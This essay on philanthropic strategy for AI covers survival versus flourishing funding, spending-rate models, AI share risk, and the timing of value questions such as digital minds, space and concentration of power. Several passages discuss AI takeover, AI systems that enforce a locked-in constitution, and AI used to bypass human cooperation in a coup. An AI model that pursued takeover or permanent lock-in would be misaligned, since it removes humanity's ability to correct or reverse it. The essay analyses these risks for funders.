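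The size of a field also limits displacement, because other funders can't withdraw more than they would have given. In the example with $2 billion for survival and $100 million for flourishing, if the newcomer gives $500 million to flourishing, the others can withdraw at most $100 million, so the field still grows by at least $400 million. If the newcomer gives the $500 million to survival, the others could in theory withdraw the same amount, leaving survival with no additional funding. Rethink Priorities also suspects that displacement is less of a problem in small fields, because fewer funders are ready to step in, but says there is little data on what funders would have done otherwise.

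Displacement can make funders look more single-minded than they are. Suppose the newcomer believes b is 0.01 and the existing funders believe it is 0.001. The newcomer puts its $500 million into flourishing. The existing funders think that is far too much, so they move their own $100 million from flourishing to survival. Flourishing then gets $500 million and survival $2.1 billion. Each side has put all its money into one aim, although each believes the field should support both.

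A grant can also attract money from other donors. Matching pledges such as Tallinn's give them a reason to contribute. Even without a match, a first large grant may do this by persuading cautious funders that a field is credible. This is more likely in flourishing work, where few organisations have a well-known backer, than in AI safety, where most do.

The opposite danger is that every funder waits for someone else to pay. An organisation that both a survival funder and a flourishing funder would support, such as one that audits AI models for secret loyalties, may then get nothing from either. The two funders can avoid this by telling each other what they would give if the other gave nothing, and then agreeing on what share of the organisation's budget each will cover.

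## Deciding how fast to spend

A funder that has chosen a split between survival and flourishing also has to decide how fast to spend. Money it keeps can earn a return and pay for more work later. But the most powerful AI may arrive before that money is spent, and by then it may be too late to use it to make the arrival safe.

Suppose the money earns 7 percent a year after inflation. A dollar kept for a year becomes $1.07, but it only helps if AI hasn't arrived by then. With a 3 percent chance of arrival each year, the kept dollar is worth 1.07 × 0.97, or about $1.04, so waiting is better than spending now. With a 13 percent chance, it is worth only 93 cents. Waiting and spending now are equally good when there is an even chance that AI arrives within about ten years, because the money doubles in that time but has a 50 percent chance of coming too late.

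This calculation assumes that a dollar will do as much good next year as it does now. The funder should spend sooner if other donors are about to fund the best projects, and later if the work is getting cheaper. Returns also diminish within each year, since a field can hire and train only so many people at once. So the funder should usually spend part of its money each year, rather than all or none of it.

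Delaying spending is riskier for work on preventing AI catastrophe than for work on improving the long-term future. Money left over after an AI takeover can't prevent it, but if humanity survives, leftover money could still pay for work on how the new world governs itself, provided that nothing important is already locked in.

### Trammell's case for patience

Philip Trammell, who helped build the SF model, is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money for years or decades so that it does more good later. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* illustrates the argument with gifts to poor people, where it is easiest to follow.

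1. Let the recipients consume y a year each, growing at a rate g.
2. Extra money is worth less to richer people. If value rises with the logarithm of consumption, a small gift of s does about s/y of good.
3. After t years of investment at a return r, the gift has grown to s(1 + r)ᵗ, and the recipients' consumption has grown to y(1 + g)ᵗ.
4. The good done has therefore changed by a factor of ((1 + r)/(1 + g))ᵗ, which is above 1 whenever r is greater than g.

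If investments return 5 percent a year and the economy grows 2 percent, money spent in thirty years would do about 2.4 times as much good as money spent now. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that this advantage disappears if returns don't exceed economic growth. The money also has to survive and still be needed. In the introduction to its interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, 80,000 Hours raises the worry that humanity might destroy itself first, or become so rich that philanthropy has little left to do. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon should take both possibilities seriously.

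It is also unclear whether the argument applies to reducing catastrophic risk. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing risk changes over time.

How fast a funder should spend also depends on what other funders do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they discount the future. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funders have an advantage because they move first and can leave later funding to the patient ones. The smaller a patient funder's share of the money, the more it gains from acting on its patience.

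In AI safety, a patient funder looking for years that other donors neglect might find that the present is more neglected than the future. Most of the new AI fortunes can't reach charities before the middle of 2027, so the field could be much more crowded in 2028 than it is now.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a detailed model of how fast to spend. It assumes a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, goes well. The numbers below are Cook's guesses.

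1. The funder starts with $4 billion. The money grows by 20 percent a year at first, about as fast as effective altruists' wealth had been growing, and eventually by 8.5 percent. Spending reduces it.
2. Spending x million dollars a year on research adds x to the power 0.3 to a stock of research, so doubling the spending produces only 1.23 times as much. About 3 percent of the stock goes out of date each year.
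3. Spending on influence over AI developers has an exponent of 0.2, so doubling it produces only 1.15 times as much. Influence fades quickly, with a half-life of 2.8 years, and competition eventually makes it 50 times as expensive as in 2015.
4. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. Each can partly replace the other.
5. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly when preparation is poor, then steeply, then levels off. In the medium case, it would have been 10 percent if AGI had arrived in 2022.
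6. The date of AGI follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. The user sets it by choosing two points, such as a 50 percent chance by 2040 and 75 percent by 2060.
7. For every year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance of success at that time. It discounts later years by 2 percent a year, mainly for other catastrophes, and adds up the results. A computer then searches for the spending path with the highest total.

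The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

In the hard case, the spending rate is highest when AGI is near and lowest when it is decades away. A funder on the flat early part of the S-curve gains little from spending a bit more, so if it has decades, it should save until it can afford to reach the steep part. If AGI is only eight years away, it doesn't have time to save that long.

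Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent. The best spending schedule improved the discounted chance of success by about 1.6 to 39 percent, depending on the case, compared with spending 4 percent a year indefinitely. These gains are relative, so the largest would raise a 30 percent chance to about 42 percent.

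Cook later reran the model with nearly all the inputs varying at random. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent, and the best plan with a single change of rate was to spend about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. For a funder in 2022 with no firm view about dates or difficulty, this was probably better advice than any single result in the table.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer think its greatest weakness is that it largely ignores research by anyone else. If universities and AI companies would do most of the necessary work anyway, the funder's schedule matters much less. The model also can't show how separate funders should react to one another.

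In a second version, the funder builds up people, skills and trust, then uses them up in a final push. The push peaks after the single most likely year for AGI, and a commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. The late peak is less strange than it sounds because, in a log-normal distribution, the most likely year comes before the median, so AGI is more likely than not to arrive after that year.

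### Why Michael Dickens found a lower rate

Michael Dickens found much lower spending rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and humanity survives only if the research done by then exceeds an unknown amount. If it survives, the funder can spend any remaining money on other good things.

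If the median date for AGI is around 2050, the best plan is to invest everything while AGI is very unlikely to come within the decade, then spend about 30 percent of capital per decade, or 3 percent a year, once the median date is within a few decades. If the median date is ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade, then 1 or 2 percent a year if AGI still hasn't appeared.

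The difference arises mainly because the two models value leftover money differently. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making AGI go well, so unspent money has no value in itself. Dickens values leftover money by its logarithm, which falls ever more steeply as the money runs out, so the funder always has a strong reason to keep some. An earlier draft of Dickens's essay gave leftover money no value, and in that version the funder spent far more each decade, sometimes everything it had.

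Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder can wait and catch up later. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending ten times as much in one year produces only about twice as much research, so a late rush is wasteful. Their funder also needs influence, which becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

Cook and Corlouer's assumption suits a budget reserved for survival. A funder who also wants to help humanity flourish is closer to Dickens's case, because leftover money could support that work if humanity survives. But Dickens acknowledges that money might become almost useless after AGI, and a funder who expects that should ignore the value of leftover money and spend faster. In the discussion below the essay, Dickens guessed that the best spending rate was probably higher than the rate at the time among donors focused on the long-run future.

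### What a better forecast is worth

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast of AI timelines. Cook compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, to the forecast then on Metaculus, with a median of 2039. If a funder was almost certain of the Metaculus forecast, then became almost certain of the shorter one and changed its spending to match, its discounted chance of success rose by about 40 percent. Switching from the shorter forecast to the Metaculus one raised it by about 20 percent.

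Moving less than ten percentage points of confidence from one forecast to the other brought little or no gain, especially for a funder who started out evenly divided. When making AGI safe was hard, funders who had been very confident in the short forecast and were wrong gained the most from changing their minds, because they had been spending capital they would need later. Research into AI timelines is therefore most useful to funders who are nearly certain of a date, and an undecided funder has little reason to delay grants while it refines its forecast.

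### How today's shorter forecasts change the rate

Dickens's main case used a median of 2050, and Cook and Corlouer's middle case used 2040. Today's forecasts are earlier, and a simplified version of Cook and Corlouer's model gives a rough estimate of how much that matters.

1. Let AI have the same chance of arriving each year, at a continuous rate h, and let money earn a return r.
2. Let spending x a year add x to the power η to the stock of research, with η at 0.3 as before.
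3. Suppose the chance of success rises in proportion to the research completed before AI arrives.
4. The best plan is then to spend the same share of the remaining capital every year, (h − ηr)/(1 − η).

With a 7 percent return, the formula gives these rates.

| Even chance of arrival within | Chance of arrival each year | Share of capital to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3% | 2% |
| 10 years | 7% | 7% |
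| 5 years | 13% | 17% |
| 3 years | 21% | 30% |

Shortening the forecast from twenty years to five raises the spending rate about eightfold. The rates themselves are less reliable than this trend, because the formula leaves out influence, the S-curve and any value in leftover money. Cook and Corlouer's short case in 2022 had a median eight years away. The formula gives about 9 percent for that case, while their full model gave 25 to 35 percent.

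A funder who doesn't know when AI will arrive has a further reason to prepare for early dates. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that only people working now can prepare for early arrival, while many more will have time to prepare for late arrival, so each person adds more by working on the early case. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using median guesses from a few colleagues. They thought the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, but that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it and that the late case would get ten times as many resources in total. Multiplying these numbers gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable.

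In a second model, work attracts more work, so early effort on the late case keeps growing, which makes the late case about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. If the two cases were equally likely, as a funder might reasonably think today, and the other guesses stayed the same, the early case would be 15 times as valuable as the late one in the first model and 3 times as valuable in the second.

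Cotton-Barratt's early period ran until about 2035, so preparing for it means looking beyond the next two years. The closest recent successor to these models, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that people who can start safety work immediately have the most influence if full automation comes early, but that funders should focus on dates nearer 2035. In the 2027 scenario, the field would run short of skilled people before money, and would struggle to find useful ways to spend tens of billions of dollars.

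Two Forethought researchers estimated that if humanity avoided a takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. A grant would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point reduction in the 2035 scenario. Forethought calls these estimates rough guesses and thinks a slightly different model could reverse the order. A funder also has to weight each scenario by how likely it thinks that scenario is. If 2027 seemed twice as likely as 2035, money would have to do more than twice as much good in the 2035 scenario to justify focusing on it.

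Planning for 2035 limits how fast a funder can spend. At a 7 percent return, a $1 billion fund that gives away 10 percent a year would still have about $710 million at the end of 2035. If it gave away 25 percent a year, it would have about $140 million. When AGI seemed likely to come soon, Cook and Corlouer's model seldom favoured saving money for scenarios in which it came later. But the model assumed that returns to spending would always diminish at the same rate, although Cook and Corlouer thought grantmakers could build up the field so that it used later money better.

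Forethought gives different advice for flourishing work. It expects this work to have most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to automate its own research, because humanity is more likely to survive a slower transition. Forethought is unsure whether the work could also achieve more in that case. Supporters of the work would have more time and knowledge, but probably less influence over AI companies, which may be more willing now to listen to unusual concerns such as digital sentience. A flourishing project that depends on access to those companies should therefore get its money early, even if its funder expects a slow transition.

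### Filling gaps before the new money arrives

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving advised donors with money they can use now to try to spend it faster. In the debate Asterisk published, Berger reasoned that if much more money is coming, there may be fewer cost-effective gaps to fill later. Early donors can also build organisations that will be able to use the larger sums. Coefficient Giving is trying to do both.

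The prospect of new donors is a good reason for survival funders to move quickly, as long as those donors support the same kinds of work. If a safety lab will easily raise money in 2028, a grant in 2027 pays for a year of work that would otherwise not happen, while waiting until 2028 may mostly replace money that another donor would have given.

The first part of the argument is weaker for flourishing, because new donors may ignore the field, as most existing ones do, and its gaps would then remain in 2028. The second part is stronger, because few organisations working on flourishing could use a sudden increase in money. Training a first group of researchers now would give later donors something to fund.

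Rob Reich, who was more worried about money sitting idle, suggested that anyone using a donor-advised fund should commit to paying out 10 or 20 percent a year. Such a commitment guards against endless delay, though paying out 20 percent a year would leave much less for the mid-2030s.

### Waiting for cheaper AI labour

The strongest new reason to wait is that AI may soon do much of the work that safety organisations now pay people to do. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder could pay for as many equally skilled copies as it likes, without searching for candidates. This could make large sums far easier to use.

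A falling price for work has the same effect as a higher return on savings. If a dollar bought 20 percent more work each year and AI had an even chance of arriving within five years, the best spending rate in the simplified model would drop from 17 percent to about 9 percent. If AI had an even chance of arriving within ten years instead, the funder should spend nothing yet. If the price halved every year, waiting would be better unless AI had at least an even chance of arriving within about three years.

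These results assume that AI can do all the work, which is far too optimistic. People still have to choose the questions, check the answers and persuade governments to act on them. AI capable of the hardest safety research may appear only shortly before dangerous AI. Forethought expects a long period of useful, controllable AI labour mainly if progress is slow. On its 2027 timeline, there would be little time to use that labour before superintelligence arrived.

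A funder can time its grants according to how much cheaper AI is likely to make the work. It could postpone a large set of routine software experiments for a year, but should pay now to train research managers or build trust with officials, since both take time and will help it use AI labour well later. In work on improving the long-term future, software for public deliberation will probably get much cheaper, but bringing citizens together to use it will not.

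### Keeping a reserve for a crisis

A funder may also want to hold some money back for an emergency. Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund is partly meant for this. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that the fund's organisers hoped to raise $100 million and then turn it into a separate charity. Trammell, who sat on its management committee, expected the fund to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding".

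Cook and Corlouer examined an emergency in which a funder learns that AGI is about to arrive. If the funder had six months' warning and could spend a tenth of its money in that time, the outcome was 36 percent better than with no warning. If it had a year's warning and could spend a fifth, the outcome was 56 percent better. The possibility of a warning also increased the best spending rate before any warning came.

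These results need extra caution because the comparison between spending before and after the warning depends on whether the user enters money in dollars or millions of dollars. This happens because the model uses different exponents for the two periods. Cook and Corlouer's main results don't have this problem because they assume no warning.

Cook expected money to achieve little in the last few months, since only a few people inside AI companies might have the knowledge and access to do useful research. Cook guessed that doubling emergency spending would produce only about 4 percent more research and 7 percent more influence. If so, a reserve a tenth as large would do roughly 80 to 90 percent as much good, which supports keeping a small reserve. The funder would also need to decide in advance what counts as an emergency and who could use the money within days.

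The collapse of a major donor is easier to prepare for. When Cook and Corlouer published their model in October 2022, they estimated effective altruists' wealth at $32.3 billion, and more than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Less than three weeks later, FTX filed for bankruptcy. A funder with a cash reserve could have kept good projects going while they looked for other support, but only if that reserve hadn't been tied up in FTX.

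### The risk in holding AI shares

Some funders who hold shares in Anthropic and OpenAI may see them as a useful hedge, because if AI advances faster than expected, the shares should rise just as safety work becomes more urgent.

Shares in today's leading AI companies are a weaker hedge than they appear. Forethought thinks they are most valuable on short timelines, since on longer ones a slump could destroy much of their value or rivals could overtake the companies. But it also expects skilled people to be scarcer than money on short timelines. The shares would therefore tend to pay best when extra money is hardest to use, and could lose much of their value when a funder has time to build something with the money. A funder holding them also loses money if its own grants succeed in slowing AI down.

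Share prices can also move a lot without a comparable change in AI. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that when trading in Anthropic's shares began on November 19, 2026, the price passed $111, well above the $83 offer price, then dropped to around $97 within minutes. The next day it was around $86, according to *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, gives a low of $73.85 on November 25 and a close of $121.04 on December 3. A donor would have needed 1.35 million shares to fund a $100 million grant at the low, but only 830,000 at the closing price eight days later.

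快科技 attributes these swings partly to the small proportion of Anthropic's shares that investors could trade. That proportion will grow as lock-ups expire and early shareholders become free to sell. In *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, Moadel (2026) thinks these expiries and sales by insiders could determine whether the price holds. Those insiders include the founders and employees who have pledged to give, and if many of them sell at once to fund their donations, they may reduce the value of one another's pledges.

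Owning shares in several AI companies offers limited protection, because the shares can fall together. In October, AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Anthropic's fall in November also came during a wider drop in AI shares (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*). A bad month for one company could therefore shrink the budgets of both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors, and grantees who rely on both would have no other funder.

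For a single large funder, swings in wealth do fairly little harm on average. If the good done rises with the 0.3 power of spending, an even bet on gaining or losing half the money lowers the expected good by only about 3 percent. The greater harm comes when a funder has promised three years of salaries and can pay for only one. A funder can avoid this by selling enough shares to cover its reserve and the grants it has promised. Donors who can't sell until 2027 can start with smaller promises and add to them once they have the cash.

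## Deciding whether questions of value should be funded now or later

A funder can postpone work on improving the long-term future more safely than work on preventing AI catastrophe, as long as nothing important becomes irreversible in the meantime. A funder with a limited budget may be tempted to leave questions of value, such as whether AI systems can suffer or who should own other star systems, until the danger of catastrophe has passed.

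### The case for waiting

Some philosophers hope that once humanity is safe, it will enter a long reflection, a period of perhaps centuries in which society puts off irreversible steps while it works out what it values. MacAskill mentions this as one form viatopia could take. If a long reflection is likely, money spent on moral questions today funds early work that others will later redo much better.

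People who take up these questions later would know what advanced AI is like, while we have to guess. They could use AI systems that follow longer arguments than any person can, and they might have lost some of our prejudices. If the most enlightened philanthropists of 1850 had been able to set humanity's values permanently, they would have abolished slavery, but many would also have entrenched some views about women and empire that few people now defend.

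MacAskill shares much of this caution, since he thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like. He and the people who want to wait disagree mainly about whether these questions will stay open without anyone's help.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a decision becomes irreversible before wiser answers arrive. A grant made now helps in that case, while money saved for later helps only if the decision is still open. If the grant would make a good early decision one percentage point more likely, its average benefit is 0.3 points. To match it, the saved money would have to make a good late decision about 0.43 points more likely. That seems unlikely, because a safe, rich society with capable AI would have little need for philanthropic funding of philosophy.

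The case for waiting is therefore a poor reason to save money for moral research in 2045, and a better reason to spend it on survival and trust later generations with the moral questions. If the chance of an early, irreversible decision were 1 percent instead of 30, the grant's average benefit would fall to 0.01 points, and survival work would probably be better.

A grant can also do harm by settling a question that would otherwise have stayed open. If today's answer has a 30 percent chance of being right and a later one would have an 80 percent chance, making today's answer permanent lowers the chance of ending up with the right one by 50 percentage points. No plausible benefit from acting early would make up for that, unless somebody else was about to impose a worse answer.

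### Whether aligned AI will settle moral questions

The case for waiting, which people often shorten to "aligned AI will solve it", depends on people accepting an AI system's moral conclusions and acting on them. The system might find better moral arguments than any philosopher has, and people might still ignore them. Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody held a moral consultation before building the first factory farm, and doubts that the world would listen if a superintelligent AI told us that eating meat was terribly wrong.

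It is also unclear what the AI would be aligned with. An AI aligned with a meat company will help it produce cheaper meat, and one aligned with animal campaigners will help them oppose the company. Better AI may do little to resolve such a conflict. Someone has to choose an AI system's aims before it can advise anyone, so aligned AI can't make that first choice for us.

The claim is more convincing for research than for decisions. If a philosopher publishes a flawed comparison of theories of wellbeing in 2027, an AI system can redo the work in 2035 and little is lost. It would be harder to recall self-copying probes sent to other galaxies, or to take votes away from a billion digital citizens who could outvote the attempt. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we may settle space and take other irreversible steps before AI can answer the moral questions they raise.

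Some research can't wait either, because the evidence will disappear. Nobody in 2040 will be able to survey the voters of 2027 about rights for AI, before most of them had formed a fixed opinion.

People in the AI industry are already arguing about how much to leave to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI should take over some "life-critical" decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have publicly argued for keeping people in charge.

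Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and thinks society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Mills relies partly on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's rivals benefit if the public thinks Anthropic is eager to give up control, so the companies may differ less than they appear to.

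Dean Ball, who leads a long-term strategy team at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry no longer treat the matter as a choice. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an AI lab employee who fits that description. The employee didn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, but could see no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying.

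These remarks come from a few people and don't commit any company to a policy. But a funder who plans to leave moral questions to aligned AI has already taken a side in the dispute. The plan is fairly safe if AI only gives advice, because people can ignore the advice. It is much riskier if the AI also controls the police, the budget or the training of its successors, because people may then be unable to reverse the decision.

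### Why some choices may not stay open

Very few regimes or creeds have lasted, which gives some support to the worry that work on flourishing can't steer the distant future. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers that past instability doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles into a slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children grow up with different values, and founders can't control their institutions after death. New inventions and foreign rivals have also brought change. Advanced AI could weaken all of these causes.

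Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make extreme kinds of lock-in technically possible. They define a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can keep changing. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might be unrecognisable a thousand years later, but the long-run result could still depend on which country had won.

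Forethought describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely.

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It makes all military and police AI obey the constitution and bring disputes to the enforcing system.
3. It stores copies of that system in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether later versions have drifted from their goals.

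Reloading the original would be like bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were trained to do.

People can deliberately bring about lock-in only if they can build AI that reliably keeps the goals they give it. Better alignment therefore makes an AI takeover less likely but deliberate lock-in easier. This gives a funder whose survival work succeeds more reason to worry about who will use the aligned AI.

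A government could also gain permanent control in stages. It might be secure for only ten years, use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable. He expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement with no model behind it, and it depends heavily on AGI arriving. When he wrote, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 percent.

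A funder who thinks nobody can predict which surviving future would be better will also struggle to justify some survival work. If AI took control from humanity, it would probably build its own civilisation, so preventing a takeover improves the long-run future only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. Most people would say it would be worse. MacAskill sees no good reason to be confident about that while taking no view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

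None of this shows that a grant can help. It can help only if someone is about to make a lasting choice and the grant can influence that choice in time.

### The values and rules given to AI systems

The companies that build AI models make the most immediate of these choices, which is how the models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

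Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI also added default rules on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. In setting these rules, OpenAI has already answered moral questions, and a model that follows them needs a standard for when persuasion becomes manipulation and a way to decide whose norms to follow where people disagree.

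Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, though the new headings might suggest a bigger change. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

OpenAI can revise this document whenever it likes, but its contents would become harder to change if models trained on one version helped to write the next and judge its results, or if governments copied an early version into law. A funder should therefore treat each revision as a modest chance to improve something that may last, rather than as the final decision about AI's values.

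Outsiders could help by writing the hard cases. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world now publish model specs but have little independent guidance on writing them. They offer some guidance and list eight open problems. A grant could pay philosophers, lawyers and ordinary users from several countries to write the cases, test current models on them and publish the results before the next revision. The funder should first ask whether the staff who write the specs would read the results, since the companies can ignore them.

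### The legal status of digital minds

Legislatures and courts will eventually have to decide whether an AI system can own property, sue or vote, and whether anyone may own it. Until they do, companies will treat models as products, which could become hard to reverse if large industries come to depend on it. Bentham's Bulldog favours early work on AI rights because nearly all future beings may be digital and hardly anyone is thinking about how to protect them.

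The opposite mistake, wrongly giving digital minds the vote, could also last, because human voters might soon be too outnumbered to repeal the law. A funder who doesn't know which mistake is more likely should be wary of funding a campaign for either full rights or a permanent ban on those rights.

Asking the systems themselves may not help much. Forethought expects people to design most future beings, including their preferences. A company could build a digital mind that sincerely likes its work and never objects to its treatment. Its contentment would show that the design had succeeded, but people would still disagree about whether creating it was right. Society could also lose a source of moral progress if each generation built the next to share its opinions, because new generations have often rejected old prejudices.

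A grant could pay lawyers to draft temporary protections for AI systems that a legislature could later extend or drop, or it could fund research into which present systems, if any, have interests that count morally. Another cautious step would be to require companies to store copies of retired models. Storage is cheap, and it would let later generations revive or compensate those systems if we had wronged them. These projects have no firm deadline, but they will be easier before companies build business models around one answer to the question of whether AI systems' interests count.

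### The division of space

Space is the most speculative of these areas. Forethought thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first settlers may keep what they take. Later trades would then start from that first division. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the most powerful groups at the time of settlement would take almost everything, while an auction would favour the richest. A formal plan for sharing out the stars could also go wrong if it were based on bad principles.

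Forethought warns that space settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. It estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in minutes or hours. At today's rate, humanity would need more than 30 million years to use one minute's worth of that energy. Somebody would first have to build a vast industry in space, so people would probably have some warning, though perhaps not much if AI ran the construction.

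The governments and companies that can reach space will make the first decisions, probably about asteroids and the Moon. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that nations reserve some of space's resources for especially valuable purposes, and that international agreements include sunset clauses, which make them expire on a set date unless the parties renew them. A funder could pay a few lawyers to draft model clauses now and explain them to officials. A permanent plan for the galaxies can wait, and a permanent ban on settling them would be as hard to undo as settlement.

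### The concentration of power

The case for acting early is probably strongest for work on preventing a small group from taking control. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Once AI can do their jobs, a ruler may need only the obedience of the AI systems. The people who build and buy those systems are already deciding whom the systems will obey, so this work has to be done before AI replaces the soldiers and officials.

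Forethought thinks that people who seize total power are more likely than others to be cruel or psychopathic. A dictator might later step down or think hard about what is right, so even a world dictatorship wouldn't settle every detail of the future. But a dictator has little need to listen to critics, and people with other moral views would lose the chance to bargain for part of what they want.

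AI companies disagree about who should have the most powerful systems. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes their leaders lobbying Washington for rival plans in August, some hoping to make AI safe by spreading it widely and others by containing it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such limits could lower the risk of catastrophe, but if they also kept out new competitors, a few companies might hold the strongest AI for longer.

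A grant could pay for expert advice on the terms of such an agreement, including who may inspect the companies and when the limits expire. It could also help legislators write purchasing rules that require military and police AI to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. Even supporters of a long reflection have good reason to fund this work now, because society can't reflect freely if one person has already taken control of it.

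### Whether private donors should settle questions of value

Rich people have no special authority on how humanity should treat digital minds or divide the stars. In the debate printed by Asterisk, Rob Reich described large-scale philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence. He thinks a democracy should scrutinize this power rather than be grateful for it. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a school curriculum while on a treadmill and decided to try the idea in American schools. Reich has ideas about education too, but no comparable way to act on them.

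Reich still sees a role for philanthropy. He thinks donors can pay for long experiments that governments and markets won't support, then ask the public to adopt the ones that work. In this way, philanthropy would "audition" for legitimacy. The danger grows as donors move closer to changing public policy directly.

Reich's argument poses a particular problem for flourishing work. If a donor tests a new curriculum, the public can see the results and reject it. But if a donor helped make a moral view permanent, nobody could reject it later, so the work could never pass the public test that Reich has in mind.

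Berger first appeals to personal freedom. He sees large gifts as an extension of small ones, in which people act on their own vision of a good world, and he thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves too little room for that. He also points out that democracies neglect those who can't vote in them. People who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections, people who would live in a city's new housing often can't vote there yet, and farm animals can't vote at all.

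This second argument seems stronger when applied to the long-run future, since future generations and digital minds have no vote either. But it gives donors much more reason to draw attention to interests that voters overlook than to decide what those interests are. Donors who speak for digital minds are guessing what those minds want, and nobody can remove them if they guess badly.

Reich replied that even if donors are free to express their values, other citizens don't owe them tax breaks, perpetual foundations and little accountability. He conceded that his framework doesn't transfer easily to global giving, because there is no world democracy to judge the results. It therefore applies less well to space or AI, which affect every country.

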